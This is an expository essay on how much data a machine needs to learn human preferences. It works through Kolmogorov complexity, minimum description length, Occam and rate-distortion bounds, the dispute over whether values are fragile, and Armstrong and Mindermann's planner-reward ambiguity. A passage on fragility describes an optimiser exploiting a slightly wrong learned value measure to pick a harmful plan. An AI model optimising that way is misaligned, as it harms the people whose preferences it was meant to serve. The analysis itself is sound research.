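# How much data is needed to learn human preferences: information-theoretic bounds

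## The question and the measures it uses

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine estimates what people want from their choices, answers and written instructions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much data it takes to convey a message. If a complete description of a person's preferences takes a great many bits, a machine that starts out ignorant of them apparently has to receive at least that many bits before it can act on them. This raises a question that seems as though it should have a numerical answer: how many bits does the machine need, and how many questions or observed actions would provide them?

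*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies a formula from inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of goals from observed behaviour) and concludes that learning human values would take "at least 20 billion samples" if they vary along a thousand dimensions. With ten dimensions, the requirement falls by a factor of about 200. But the formula, as quoted in a footnote to the post, begins "it suffices that". It gives a number of demonstrations that guarantees success for one particular method, and a learner with far fewer may also succeed. A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the length of a description. A language model may represent elephants along a single direction in its internal activity, but sending an alien one number wouldn't explain elephants to it.

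### The complexity-of-value thesis

The expectation that learning human preferences takes a lot of data owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI. In the wiki article *Complexity of value*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cannot consult humans again once its makers finish it. He holds that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right things, because value consists of many independent facts that no short rule generates.

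Yudkowsky's example is an attempt to tell a machine what counts as worthwhile happiness. The machine's first candidate is a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several labelled datasets, the candidate is a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation it is a human in a perfect simulation. Each correction adds something the makers had always wanted but that their earlier answers didn't imply. Similarly, no item seems to follow from the others on the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues that even freedom can't be reduced to a means to happiness, because a powerful maximiser of happiness would leave out freedom and fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, so anyone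 who dislikes that outcome values something besides happiness.

Yudkowsky uses a counting argument to explain why he expects every attempt to reduce human values to a shorter description to fail. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has a 990-byte description. He puts the share at fewer than 1 in 1,024, but ten bytes are eighty bits, so the share is at most about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴. However, this count applies to strings drawn at random, and human values did not arise that way. The first 8,000 binary digits of π look patternless, yet a short program prints them. The argument gives a starting expectation, which is all Yudkowsky claims for it, and it is a weak one for anything that a lawful process such as evolution produced.

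He himself concedes that a very small program might in principle pick out human value by re-running entire evolutionary histories until one ended in creatures like us, though this would take an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard living beings along the way. He therefore limits the thesis to practicable and acceptable methods of building AI. An older LessWrong wiki entry on the same thesis contains a different concession, that perhaps only some values matter morally and these are simple enough to handle. So the case rests on a list whose items resist reduction and on a history of failed reductions. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) offers only a conjecture that a formal specification of many ordinary computing tasks would take over a million lines of code. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is probably right that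 the complexity of human values "appears widely assumed" in AI safety research.

If the thesis is true, nobody can write down a value specification V, a complete description of what a person or group prefers, so a machine has to learn it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which defines values as systematic preferences, reaches the same conclusion because most values are implicit, meaning that people do not notice they rely on them. But Yudkowsky remarks that if V takes 1,000 bytes, the labelled data may lack the distinctions needed to determine every byte, and 50 bytes may stay ambiguous. (Whether a gap of that size would be fatal is a separate dispute.) More data of the same kind does not help. A million labelled examples of happy families, all of them real, leave open whether a hallucinated family would do as well. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* makes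 the general point that many sets of values fit any given behaviour, and that a person can communicate only some of their values.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

Entropy extends the measure to any set of outcomes with known probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give Shannon's definition, in which outcome x has probability p(x):

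H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The entropy of N equally likely outcomes is log₂ N bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Shannon proved that the best code for a set of outcomes has an average length within one bit of their entropy.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. If a host thinks a guest is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, a reliable answer from the guest carries one bit about the preference. An answer that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits, and an answer chosen by tossing a coin carries no information.

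### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, whereas entropy depends on the probabilities that an observer assigns. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin. Its shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string, since the program can do little except contain the string and print it.

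Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A French translation of a novel has high complexity by itself but much lower complexity given the original.

The choice of programming language changes K(x) by no more than a constant that does not depend on x, because a program in one language can translate programs from another. The constant hardly matters for very long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the extreme case, where a language has a built-in command for an object, which makes that object's complexity trivially small. For example, a language with the command "print Anna's preferences" would describe Anna's preferences in one instruction. The complexity of her preferences therefore depends on what is already given. For a learner, this is its background knowledge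 θ, which may be almost nothing or an entire language model, and the relevant length is K(V|θ).

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives a short proof that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If such a program existed, it could be used to build a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity exceeds the second program's own length. The second program would then be a description of that string shorter than its shortest description, which is impossible. Any working specification of human values gives an upper bound on K(V), but because K is uncomputable, no general procedure can show that a shorter specification does not exist.

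Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can also differ greatly, and this affects the amount of data needed more than anything else in the definitions. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, while each message can be arbitrarily complex. A learner might already have two complete accounts of a person's values, each as long as an encyclopaedia, and know that one of them is correct. V is then enormous, but the learner needs only one bit, which a single well-chosen answer can provide. They also prove that average complexity equals entropy up to the complexity of the probability distribution itself. In this example the distribution is complex because it includes both accounts, which the learner had before it asked anything.

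### The two-part code

Minimum description length (MDL) turns these ideas into a rule for learning. Among the available hypotheses H, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D given the hypothesis. Another of Grünwald's strings has about four 0s for every 1. A dozen or so bits can state that proportion, and with its help the 10,000 digits cost about 0.72 bits each, so the total is a little over 7,200 bits. A hypothesis that listed every digit would leave nothing to explain and would cost 10,000 bits by itself.

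The data term has only one sensible code, which uses log₂(1/p) bits for an observation that has probability p under the hypothesis. The code for the hypothesis is harder to choose. Grünwald warns that L(H) can be very large under one code and quite small under another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that for neural networks, someone has to decide how precisely to record each parameter, and that choice changes the trade-off.

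### Preferences, rewards and policies

A person's preferences are, at their simplest, an ordering of outcomes from better to worse. A reward function gives each situation or outcome a number, higher for what the person prefers. These numbers can express more than the order. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the result that they can represent any preferences among lotteries (gambles with stated odds) that satisfy four reasonable assumptions. For example, the values 10, 9, 0 and the values 10, 1, 0 rank three dishes in the same order, but someone with the first set would choose the middle dish over a coin toss between the best and the worst, while someone with the second would choose the coin toss. Describing the reward function may therefore take more bits than describing the ranking.

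A policy is the rule that gives a person's action in every situation. A person's restaurant order depends on how they rank the dishes, but also on habit, haste and how carefully they read the menu. Two people with identical preferences can therefore have different policies, and data on behaviour are direct evidence only of the policies.

### Ten dishes

A person can rank ten dishes, with no ties, in 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A learner that assigns them equal probability has an uncertainty of log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. A yes/no question is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders. Since 21 answers can distinguish only 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders, 22 is a lower bound on the number of answers needed to guarantee finding the person's ranking.

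Asking about every pair of the ten dishes takes 45 questions, which is sufficient to rank them but far more than necessary. A learner can instead insert the dishes one by one into a growing list, finding each one's place by repeated halving, and this takes at most 25 comparisons. The best sorting method for ten items needs 22. Quoting 45 as the number required would overstate it by a factor of two, which is the same mistake as in the post with its 20 billion samples.

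Now suppose the person prefers cheaper dishes. For anyone who has the menu, "cheapest first" specifies the whole ranking. If the menu offers eight attributes to sort by, in rising or falling order, there are 16 such rules, and four bits are enough to identify one. A fifth bit is needed to show that a rule follows, not a list. The ranking then takes five bits to specify instead of 22. If the person makes one exception and puts an expensive lobster at the top, specifying the dish and its place takes at most seven more bits. On one reading of the complexity-of-value thesis, the exceptions in human values as a whole take far more bits to specify than the rules.

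Would five answers or so then be enough to learn the ranking? Yes, for a learner that already expects a rule of this kind: with 16 equally likely rules it needs about four answers, provided that its questions split the rules evenly. A learner that treats all 3,628,800 orders alike, and asks questions whose two answers it finds about equally likely, still needs about 22, just as it would for any other order. The simplicity of the preferences does nothing for it. (A lucky guess would help. Someone who suspects "cheapest first" can confirm it with nine answers, by asking whether each dish beats the next dearer one. The bound of 22 holds for a learner that has to succeed whichever order is the true one.)

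Many cases lie between an arbitrary list and a single rule. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) place n objects at known points in a d-dimensional space and assume that a person ranks them by their distance from an unknown ideal point. They count the possible orders by adding one object at a time. A single object has one order, as does any number of objects in a space of zero dimensions. Otherwise, the k-th object adds k − 1 times as many orders as the earlier objects would have in a space with one dimension fewer. If the ten dishes differ only in spiciness and the person has a favourite level of it, 46 of the 3,628,800 orders are possible. If the dishes differ in both spiciness and richness, 916 are possible.

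| What the learner knows beforehand | Possible orders | Bits | Lower bound on yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 22 |
| Ideal point in two dimensions | 916 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Ideal point in one dimension | 46 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Sorted by price, up or down | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Learning an order can take many more answers than the number of bits that identify it, even when every answer is accurate. With 1,000 dishes in two dimensions, about 37 bits identify the order, yet Jamieson and Nowak show that for some arrangements of the dishes the worst case takes at least 999 comparisons. They also show that if the learner chooses each question based on the earlier answers, the average over the possible orders is only a small multiple of d log n comparisons. If the learner picks pairs at random, it has to compare almost all of them. For ten dishes that differ only in spiciness, six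 well-chosen questions are enough to find the order, while six random ones are enough at most 13 per cent of the time. Most of the random questions add no information, because the learner could have worked out their answers from the earlier ones.

Errors also reduce the information per answer. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of answers needed to rank ten dishes that could be in any order rises from 22 to about 41. Other observations can carry much more than one bit. A person who writes out the full ranking supplies all 21.8 bits at once, and each of the "samples" in the figure of 20 billion is a whole recorded course of action, which may contain many choices.

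## What description length implies about the data required

If Yudkowsky is right that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, a lower bound on data seems to follow almost immediately.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose that a learner is a program of L bits. It has background knowledge θ, receives data D, and outputs the value specification V. Anyone who wants a program that prints V when given θ can build one by joining the learner to a copy of D. The length of the joined program is L, plus the length of the data, ℓ(D), plus a few bits to mark where the data end. The shortest program that does the same job can't be longer, so

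K(V|θ) ≤ L + ℓ(D) + O(log ℓ(D)).

Moving the terms around gives a lower bound on the data:

ℓ(D) ≥ K(V|θ) − L − O(log ℓ(D)).

The logarithmic term is tiny. Grünwald and Vitányi's chapter *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a code that uses 2 log₂ n + 1 extra bits to mark the end of an n-bit string. A string of 8 million bits needs 47 extra bits.

Suppose V takes one megabyte, or 8 million bits, to describe given θ (nobody has measured this figure), and the learner's code takes 800,000 bits. The data must then be at least 7.2 million bits long, which means at least 7.2 million answers if the questions are yes/no. The questions add no bits as long as the learner's program chooses them, because the joined program can recompute them from the earlier answers.

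Richer data reach that length absurdly fast. Compressed video at five million bits a second passes it in a second and a half, and nobody thinks that a second and a half of footage reveals all of a person's preferences. A better version of the bound counts only the bits by which D shortens the description of V. Once D is available, the learner itself is a description of V, so K(V|D,θ) is at most about L, and therefore

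K(V|θ) − K(V|D,θ) ≥ K(V|θ) − L,

again up to a small term. The left-hand side is the information in D about V. In the example it has to be 7.2 million bits, and neither the pattern of the carpet in the video nor a random slip in an answer contributes to it.

### A learner that already contains V

For any V, there is a program that ignores its data and prints V. This is consistent with the bound, because the program's length L is about K(V|θ) bits, which makes K(V|θ) − L roughly zero. So there is no lower bound on the data required for a single fixed V, however complex V is.

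A lower bound exists only if the same learner must work for many possible V. The argument that gave 22 answers for the ten dishes then applies. If any of N specifications might be the true one, the learner must receive at least log₂ N bits. If the N specifications are equally likely and the data are ten bits short of that, the learner succeeds with probability at most 1/1,024. This argument doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. If some specifications are likelier than others, the average number of yes/no answers must be at least the entropy of V given θ.

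Only ignorance of V prevents a programmer from putting it into the code. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, so somebody who writes L bits without knowing anything about V is very unlikely to include much of it by luck. But programmers are people and know a good deal about what people want. They can write into the program that people dislike pain, and every line of that kind increases L and reduces what the data have to supply. The inequality requires the code, the background knowledge and the data together to contain everything in V, but it doesn't determine how much of V has to come from the data.

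The number of bits a learner needs can be tiny, as it is when choosing between two encyclopaedia-length accounts of a person's values. About eight billion people are alive, so a learner with a complete record of everybody's preferences would need at most 33 bits to identify whose preferences it was dealing with. No such record exists, but a learner already trained on data from millions of people has something a little like it, and the amount of information it still needs about the next person may depend very little on K(V).

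### Obstacles to calculating the bound

Using the inequality to show that a learner needs more data requires a lower bound on K(V|θ), but a working specification provides only an upper bound. Running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed V so far gives upper bounds that eventually reach the true value. However, the process gives no sign when it has reached that value, a problem Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate by quoting the statisticians Barron and Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know". It is also too slow to be practical.

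An ordinary compression program can give a usable estimate of K for some kinds of data. The 2015 page *Algorithmic Information Theory* states that no program can approximate K, and mentions the compressor gzip by name. Grünwald and Vitányi write that, for many compressors, the compressed length is close to K for most strings of the kind the compressor was built for. These positions are compatible because a compressor performs well on data whose regularities its designers anticipated, but can miss by any amount on a string such as the digits of π. If human preferences have a short description, a compressor may well miss it, as it can with π.

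Gregory Chaitin, one of the three people who independently introduced Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s, proved that any sound formal system can prove lower bounds on K(x) only up to some constant c that depends on the system. A sound formal system is a set of axioms and rules that proves only true statements. Such a system can't prove K(x) > c for any particular object x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many objects.

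The proof resembles the one for uncomputability. A program can search the system's proofs until it finds one that establishes K(x) > n for some x, and then print that x. The program has to contain the axioms and rules, the number n (which takes only about log n bits) and some fixed instructions. If n is larger than the combined length of these parts, any x the program printed would have a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof it found. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the search never finds such a proof.

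The axioms of ordinary mathematics are short, so c is probably some thousands or tens of thousands of bits. Nobody will ever prove from those axioms that a particular specification of human values needs 8 million bits. The counting argument proves that very few strings of that length can be shortened by much, but not whether a particular string is one of them. Decades of failed attempts to shorten a description would be some evidence that it can't be shortened, but they wouldn't give a number to put into the inequality.

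Description length also depends on the programming language, up to an additive constant. The inequality holds in every language, as long as L and K use the same one, but a translator between two practical languages might take anything from a few hundred bytes to several megabytes, and the larger figure would far exceed a one-megabyte V. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the theory as inherently asymptotic and warn that "A statement such as K(a) = b is not very meaningful."

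The background knowledge θ matters still more. V can be described by describing θ and then V given θ, so K(V|θ) is at least K(V) − K(θ), up to a small term. If θ is a language model whose parameters occupy a trillion bits, K(θ) could be anything up to a trillion, and the inequality is sure to give a useful bound only if K(V) is larger than that. Even if human values form a long, irreducible list, K(V|θ) may be very small, because θ may already contain the list. Only experiments on particular models can show how much information about V still has to be added.

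Finally, K ignores running time. Yudkowsky concedes that a tiny program might find human values by re-running evolution, so K may be small even if the program takes too long to be useful. The natural fix is to count only programs that finish within t steps. The derivation still works, since a learner that runs in reasonable time gives a joined program that does too, and the resulting bound is at least as high as before. A time limit also removes Chaitin's obstacle in principle, because one can run every program for t steps and check which ones print V. In practice, there are too many programs to try, about 10⁹⁰ of them at a length of 300 bits.

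Limited computing time can also prevent a learner from using data that would otherwise be enough. A standard cipher can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a megabyte of output that looks random. The output has a short description, and a few hundred bits of it usually determine the rest. But without breaking the cipher, no practical learner could predict the next bit, even after seeing nearly all of the megabyte. Human preferences are surely not encrypted, but a theorem that guarantees learning when K is small and computing is unlimited has to cover such cases. This is one reason its guarantee may not apply to a real machine.

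### Theorems that give sufficient amounts

The best-known results linking description length to learning give sufficient amounts, like the formula behind the figure of 20 billion samples.

Ray Solomonoff, another of the three inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, designed an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of every computable hypothesis about a sequence's source. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, and the predictor adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. Since the true source, μ, is among the hypotheses, the predictor gives every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, up to a constant factor. Its total excess loss is therefore at most about K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is.

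Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Summed over all time and all possible next symbols, it is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. With yes/no data the errors on the two symbols are equal, so counting only one of them halves the bound to about 0.35 K(μ). If K(μ) is 8 million bits, this is 2.8 million, and the expected number of predictions in which the probability is off by 0.5 or more is at most about 11 million. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the number of mistakes is of the order of K(μ) if the source is deterministic. This is because the predictor loses more than one bit each time it gives the true next symbol a probability below one half, and its total loss is at most about K(μ) bits.

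The theorem doesn't give a number of observations after which the learner is accurate, because the predictor might do well for a billion observations and then make most of its errors. Some sources of that complexity can also be predicted with fewer errors. The errors are necessary, roughly, only for a class of sources. For example, if a sequence may begin with any 8 million bits, every predictor gets half of them wrong on average. For a person's recorded behaviour, μ, the source of the data, includes both the person's policy and the situations they met, so it may be far more complex than V. Predicting what someone does also isn't the same as knowing what they prefer.

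No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examined how much of the guarantee holds for an approximate predictor whose average loss, over sequences drawn from the prior, exceeds the ideal by η bits. The additional prediction error is only of order η when averaged over sources according to the prior, but it can grow as η·2^K for an individual source. They prove that this worst case occurs for infinitely many sources.

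The construction starts with an opening stretch of data so unusual that the ideal predictor gives it a probability q. The approximate predictor matches the ideal one except after that opening, where it replaces the next N predictions with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening occurs only with probability q, so the average added loss is at most qN bits. For a source that always begins with this opening, all N predictions are useless. With q = 2⁻³⁰ and an average added loss of a thousandth of a bit, N is about a million. For such a source of 30 bits, the ideal predictor's total squared error would be about 21 plus a constant, while the approximate predictor's is over half a million.

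If a learner's approximation errors fall in this way, it could do well for nearly everyone but badly for people whose values are rare in its training data. Li and Teng also show that if each source is at most C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is of order log C + Cη. They take this as a reason to collect or generate extra data for important but under-represented tasks. Their theorems are about prediction in general, so applying them to preferences is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

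### The Occam bound

The Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations, gives a number of examples that is enough for a learned rule to be wrong, with high probability, in at most a fraction ε of new situations. It assumes that V can be written as a rule that answers yes or no in every situation, that this rule takes K bits to describe, and that the learner receives correctly labelled situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner can then output any rule of at most K bits that agrees with all the examples.

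A rule that is wrong more often than that agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are about 2^K rules to consider, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most 2^K e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For K = 8 million, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 5.5 million and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 550 million examples. Nearly all of these come from K, which adds 69 examples per bit, while requiring 95 per cent confidence adds 300 in total.

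A learner may need far fewer than the 550 million examples given by the Occam bound. Suppose a person accepts any price below a limit, and the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, has 8 million random binary digits. The rule's complexity, K, is about 8 million bits, so the Occam bound again gives 550 million examples. But if the example prices are spread evenly over the scale, a learner that estimates the limit as the highest accepted price needs only about 300 examples to be wrong in at most 1 per cent of new cases, with 95 per cent confidence. If the learner can choose the prices, it can locate the limit to within 1 per cent of the scale in seven questions. The remaining digits add to K but make almost no difference to which prices the person will accept.

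At the other extreme, if any of the 2^K rules might be the true one and the learner has to find it exactly, it needs at least 8 million answers. So for the same K, the learner may need seven answers, 8 million, or more, depending on what else is known about the set of possible rules and how accurate the learner has to be.

The guarantees for minimum description length take better account of this. Grünwald and Vitányi report a result by Barron and Cover: if the true distribution is among those that the learner considers, two-part MDL eventually finds it, and from a reasonably small sample. A version with error rates bounds the expected error after n observations, up to a constant factor, by the smallest value over all hypotheses H of

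L(H)/n + (the inaccuracy of H),

where inaccuracy is the average number of extra bits per observation that H costs compared with the truth, and the code for hypotheses is slightly longer than usual. With a million observations, an exact description of 8 million bits contributes 8 to this sum. A rough description of 10,000 bits contributes only 0.01 plus its inaccuracy. The learner can therefore do well long before it has enough data to pin down V, provided that some short description is nearly right. Whether one exists is a fact about human preferences, and the theorem can't supply it.

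### Allowing for approximation

Rate-distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, measures how many bits are needed when an approximate answer will do. It needs a probability distribution over the possible V and a measure of distortion, which is the cost of acting on an estimate V̂ when the truth is V. The rate-distortion function is the least information that keeps the average distortion at or below d:

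R(d) = min I(V; V̂), over all ways of producing V̂ with average distortion ≤ d.

An estimate can't contain more information about V than the data and background knowledge it came from, so a learner needs at least R(d) bits from the data to keep its average distortion at or below d, however much computing power it has. The distribution over V used to compute R(d) already reflects θ.

An approximate description of V takes fewer bits than an exact one, and how many fewer depends on how distortion is measured. Suppose V consists of 8 million independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to go either way and all equally important. Tolerating errors in 1 per cent of them lowers the requirement from 8 million bits to about 7.4 million, and tolerating errors in 5 per cent lowers it to about 5.7 million. If V instead consists of a thousand independent traits, each a real number that follows a bell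 curve across the population, an exact description would take infinitely many bits. Describing each trait with a typical error of a tenth of its standard deviation takes about 3,300 bits in total, and each further halving of the error takes another thousand.

Grünwald and Vitányi describe a counterpart for individual objects, in which the first part of a description gives the object's structure and the second gives its accidental details. Their example is a picture of rain sent through a low-capacity channel. The sender transmits only that it is raining and what sort of rain it is, and the receiver draws the drops at random. The new picture is just as good for most purposes, even though almost every drop differs from the original.

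Much of what a person prefers may be detail that can be lost with little harm. If a machine that cooks for someone lacks their ranking of forty pasta shapes, it can fill the gap at random or ask. A few other details, such as an allergy, can't be replaced by a random guess. The measure of distortion has to distinguish the two kinds of detail before anyone calculates R(d). But a measure of how bad each error would be is already a large part of a value specification. The theory turns that measure into a number of bits, but how bad each error would be is exactly what people disagree about when they argue over whether human values are fragile.

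### The dispute over fragility

In Yudkowsky's example, the data determine 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification and leave 50 ambiguous. He expects such a gap to be disastrous because, in his view, a small change to an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would sharply reduce the value of the resulting world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* and lists the cases behind it. If the specification omits boredom, the future might be one optimised experience repeated for ever. If it omits contact with reality, people might spend their lives in simulations, and if it omits consciousness, there might be flourishing with nobody there to experience it.

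Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose objection Carlsmith cites, replies that these are particular ways of being slightly wrong, because each removes an entire dimension of value. Someone listing what matters may well leave out a dimension, just as someone describing a face may forget to mention nostrils. A system that learns from examples usually makes different errors. Neural networks that generate faces do not leave out the nose, even without being given a list of parts.

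Counting bytes also makes the claim look stronger than it is. The shortest program for an object has no redundancy, so altering one byte will typically produce something unrelated or nothing at all. This is also true of the shortest program for a railway timetable, but it doesn't make the timetable fragile. A longer description with some repetition can lose the same number of bytes and still be readable. Whether 50 wrong bytes are fatal therefore depends on the code and on which bytes are wrong. Moreover, a learner that is uncertain about V doesn't make mistakes by altering random bytes in the shortest code.

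Another reply is that most of a long specification would consist of secondary details. Only a small part of medical knowledge concerns the mistakes that kill patients quickly, and medical schools teach that part first. If human values have a similar structure, a machine that has learned 99.9 per cent of them has probably learned the essentials. But the missing 0.1 per cent could still include an essential. A doctor who knows every textbook by heart but confuses milligrams with micrograms has also learned more than 99.9 per cent of medicine. It is therefore not enough for the essentials to be few; the learner must also get them right. That is plausible when they appear often in the data, and much less so when everyone takes them for granted and so rarely states them.

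Carlsmith's best general argument for fragility, of those he knows, is about optimisation. Two measures of value can agree closely on ordinary options but diverge when a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range for the highest-scoring option. He does not think the argument is airtight, because it does not settle when and why the measures stop agreeing.

If a learned measure of value is wrong by at most ε for every possible outcome, the outcome it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the true best, however hard the machine searches. This is because the measure overrates its top choice by at most ε and underrates the true best by at most ε. Guarantees such as the Occam bound are much weaker, since they only limit how often the learner is wrong in situations like those in the data. Suppose a system scores a million plans and gets 99 per cent of them right. An error would rarely matter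 if the system picked a plan at random, but if it picks the plan with the highest score, one terrible plan among the 10,000 it has misjudged can be enough to cause a bad choice. Similarly, a search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat tends to produce a noisy pattern. The risk therefore depends on how accurate the learner is in unusual cases and how hard the machine searches among them.

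Carlsmith also points out that the argument, if it has no limits, applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with simulated lives or endlessly repeated bliss, and on the strong view of fragility, their ideal futures would be worthless to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce futures far better than worthless. If he is right, differences as large as those between people don't necessarily make a future worthless, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. It is weaker evidence about machines, whose errors could be of a different kind.

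Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues for a related kind of fragility on other grounds. It concludes that because a single flaw might remove much of the future's value, the future could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved, even with great abundance, no obvious catastrophe, and most people getting most of what they want for themselves. The essay measures this shortfall against the best achievable future, and acknowledges that a world could fail by that standard and still be wonderful in absolute terms. The tolerable distortion d therefore depends on which standard one adopts.

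Fragility also depends on whether people can correct the machine later. If they can't, as Yudkowsky assumes, the machine never gets the missing 50 bytes (400 bits). A machine that detected the ambiguity and asked about it before doing anything irreversible could, in the best case, resolve it with 400 yes/no answers.

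## Why the shortest explanation of behaviour does not reveal preferences

Guarantees such as the Occam bound require correctly labelled examples of what a person prefers, but behaviour also reflects habits, mistakes and false beliefs. If a learner watched someone long enough to know their policy perfectly, could it find their preferences by looking for the simplest explanation of that policy?

### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

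Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour need not reveal their preferences. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which R is the reward function and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

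Their first theorem is that every reward function R is compatible with every policy π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Ben always chooses fruit over cake at breakfast and lunch, but cake over fruit late in the evening. His friends would probably say that he prefers fruit but gives in to temptation when he is tired. That is one compatible pair, and the table gives four others.

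| Pair | Rewards for fruit and cake | Planner | What a machine maximising R would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 and 0 at every meal | Takes the higher reward by day, and cake in the evening whatever the rewards | Fruit, fruit, fruit |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 and 0 at every meal | Takes fruit, fruit, cake whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 by day, 0 and 1 in the evening | Takes the higher reward | Fruit, fruit, cake |
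| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 by day, 0 and −1 in the evening | Takes the lower reward | Cake, cake, fruit |
| Sensible with both signs reversed | −1 and 0 at every meal | Takes the lower reward by day, and cake in the evening whatever the rewards | Cake, cake, cake |

All five pairs predict Ben's choices perfectly. The greedy pair isn't absurd here, because the evening cake might be a treat he looks forward to. Over a whole life, though, it would imply that he wanted to forget his keys and miss his train every time he did so.

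If only the better food at each meal matters, Ben's example has 8 possible reward functions and 8 possible policies, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 planners. Each reward function is compatible with Ben's policy under exactly 2,097,152 of them. A learner that begins with all pairs of planner and reward function equally likely therefore has 27 bits of uncertainty about the pair. Observing the policy removes three of those bits but leaves the reward function as uncertain as before. If the learner knew that Ben's planner was greedy, the same three bits would identify his reward function completely.

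Hedging helps only a little. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the example, a machine that tosses a coin at every meal serves the wrong food half the time, and any other rule does worse for some preferences Ben might have.

### Why simplicity does not select the sensible pair

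Learning theory has many results like this first theorem, known as No Free Lunch theorems. Favouring simple hypotheses usually gets around them, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not do so when the task is to infer preferences from behaviour.

A short program can compute π from the simplest pair compatible with it by applying that pair's planner to its reward function. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs in the table. The program builds the indifferent planner by wrapping π in a function that ignores its input. It builds the greedy pair's reward function by giving 1 to an action if π would take it and 0 otherwise, and the greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair,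 where c is the length of the extra code.

Reversing the signs of both the planner p and the reward R leaves the policy unchanged for every pair, including the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that does with R what p would do with −R, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. A learner that relies on simplicity alone therefore has almost no reason to think that Ben likes fruit rather than that he hates it and is very bad at avoiding it.

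Other measures of simplicity do no better. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner adds no penalty, because it takes no longer to run than the policy does. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this, in which the planner reads the reward function's code, identifies its form and runs the policy once. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help, since the zero reward is the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. Requiring the halves to have similar complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ben is indifferent by day and greedy in the evening.

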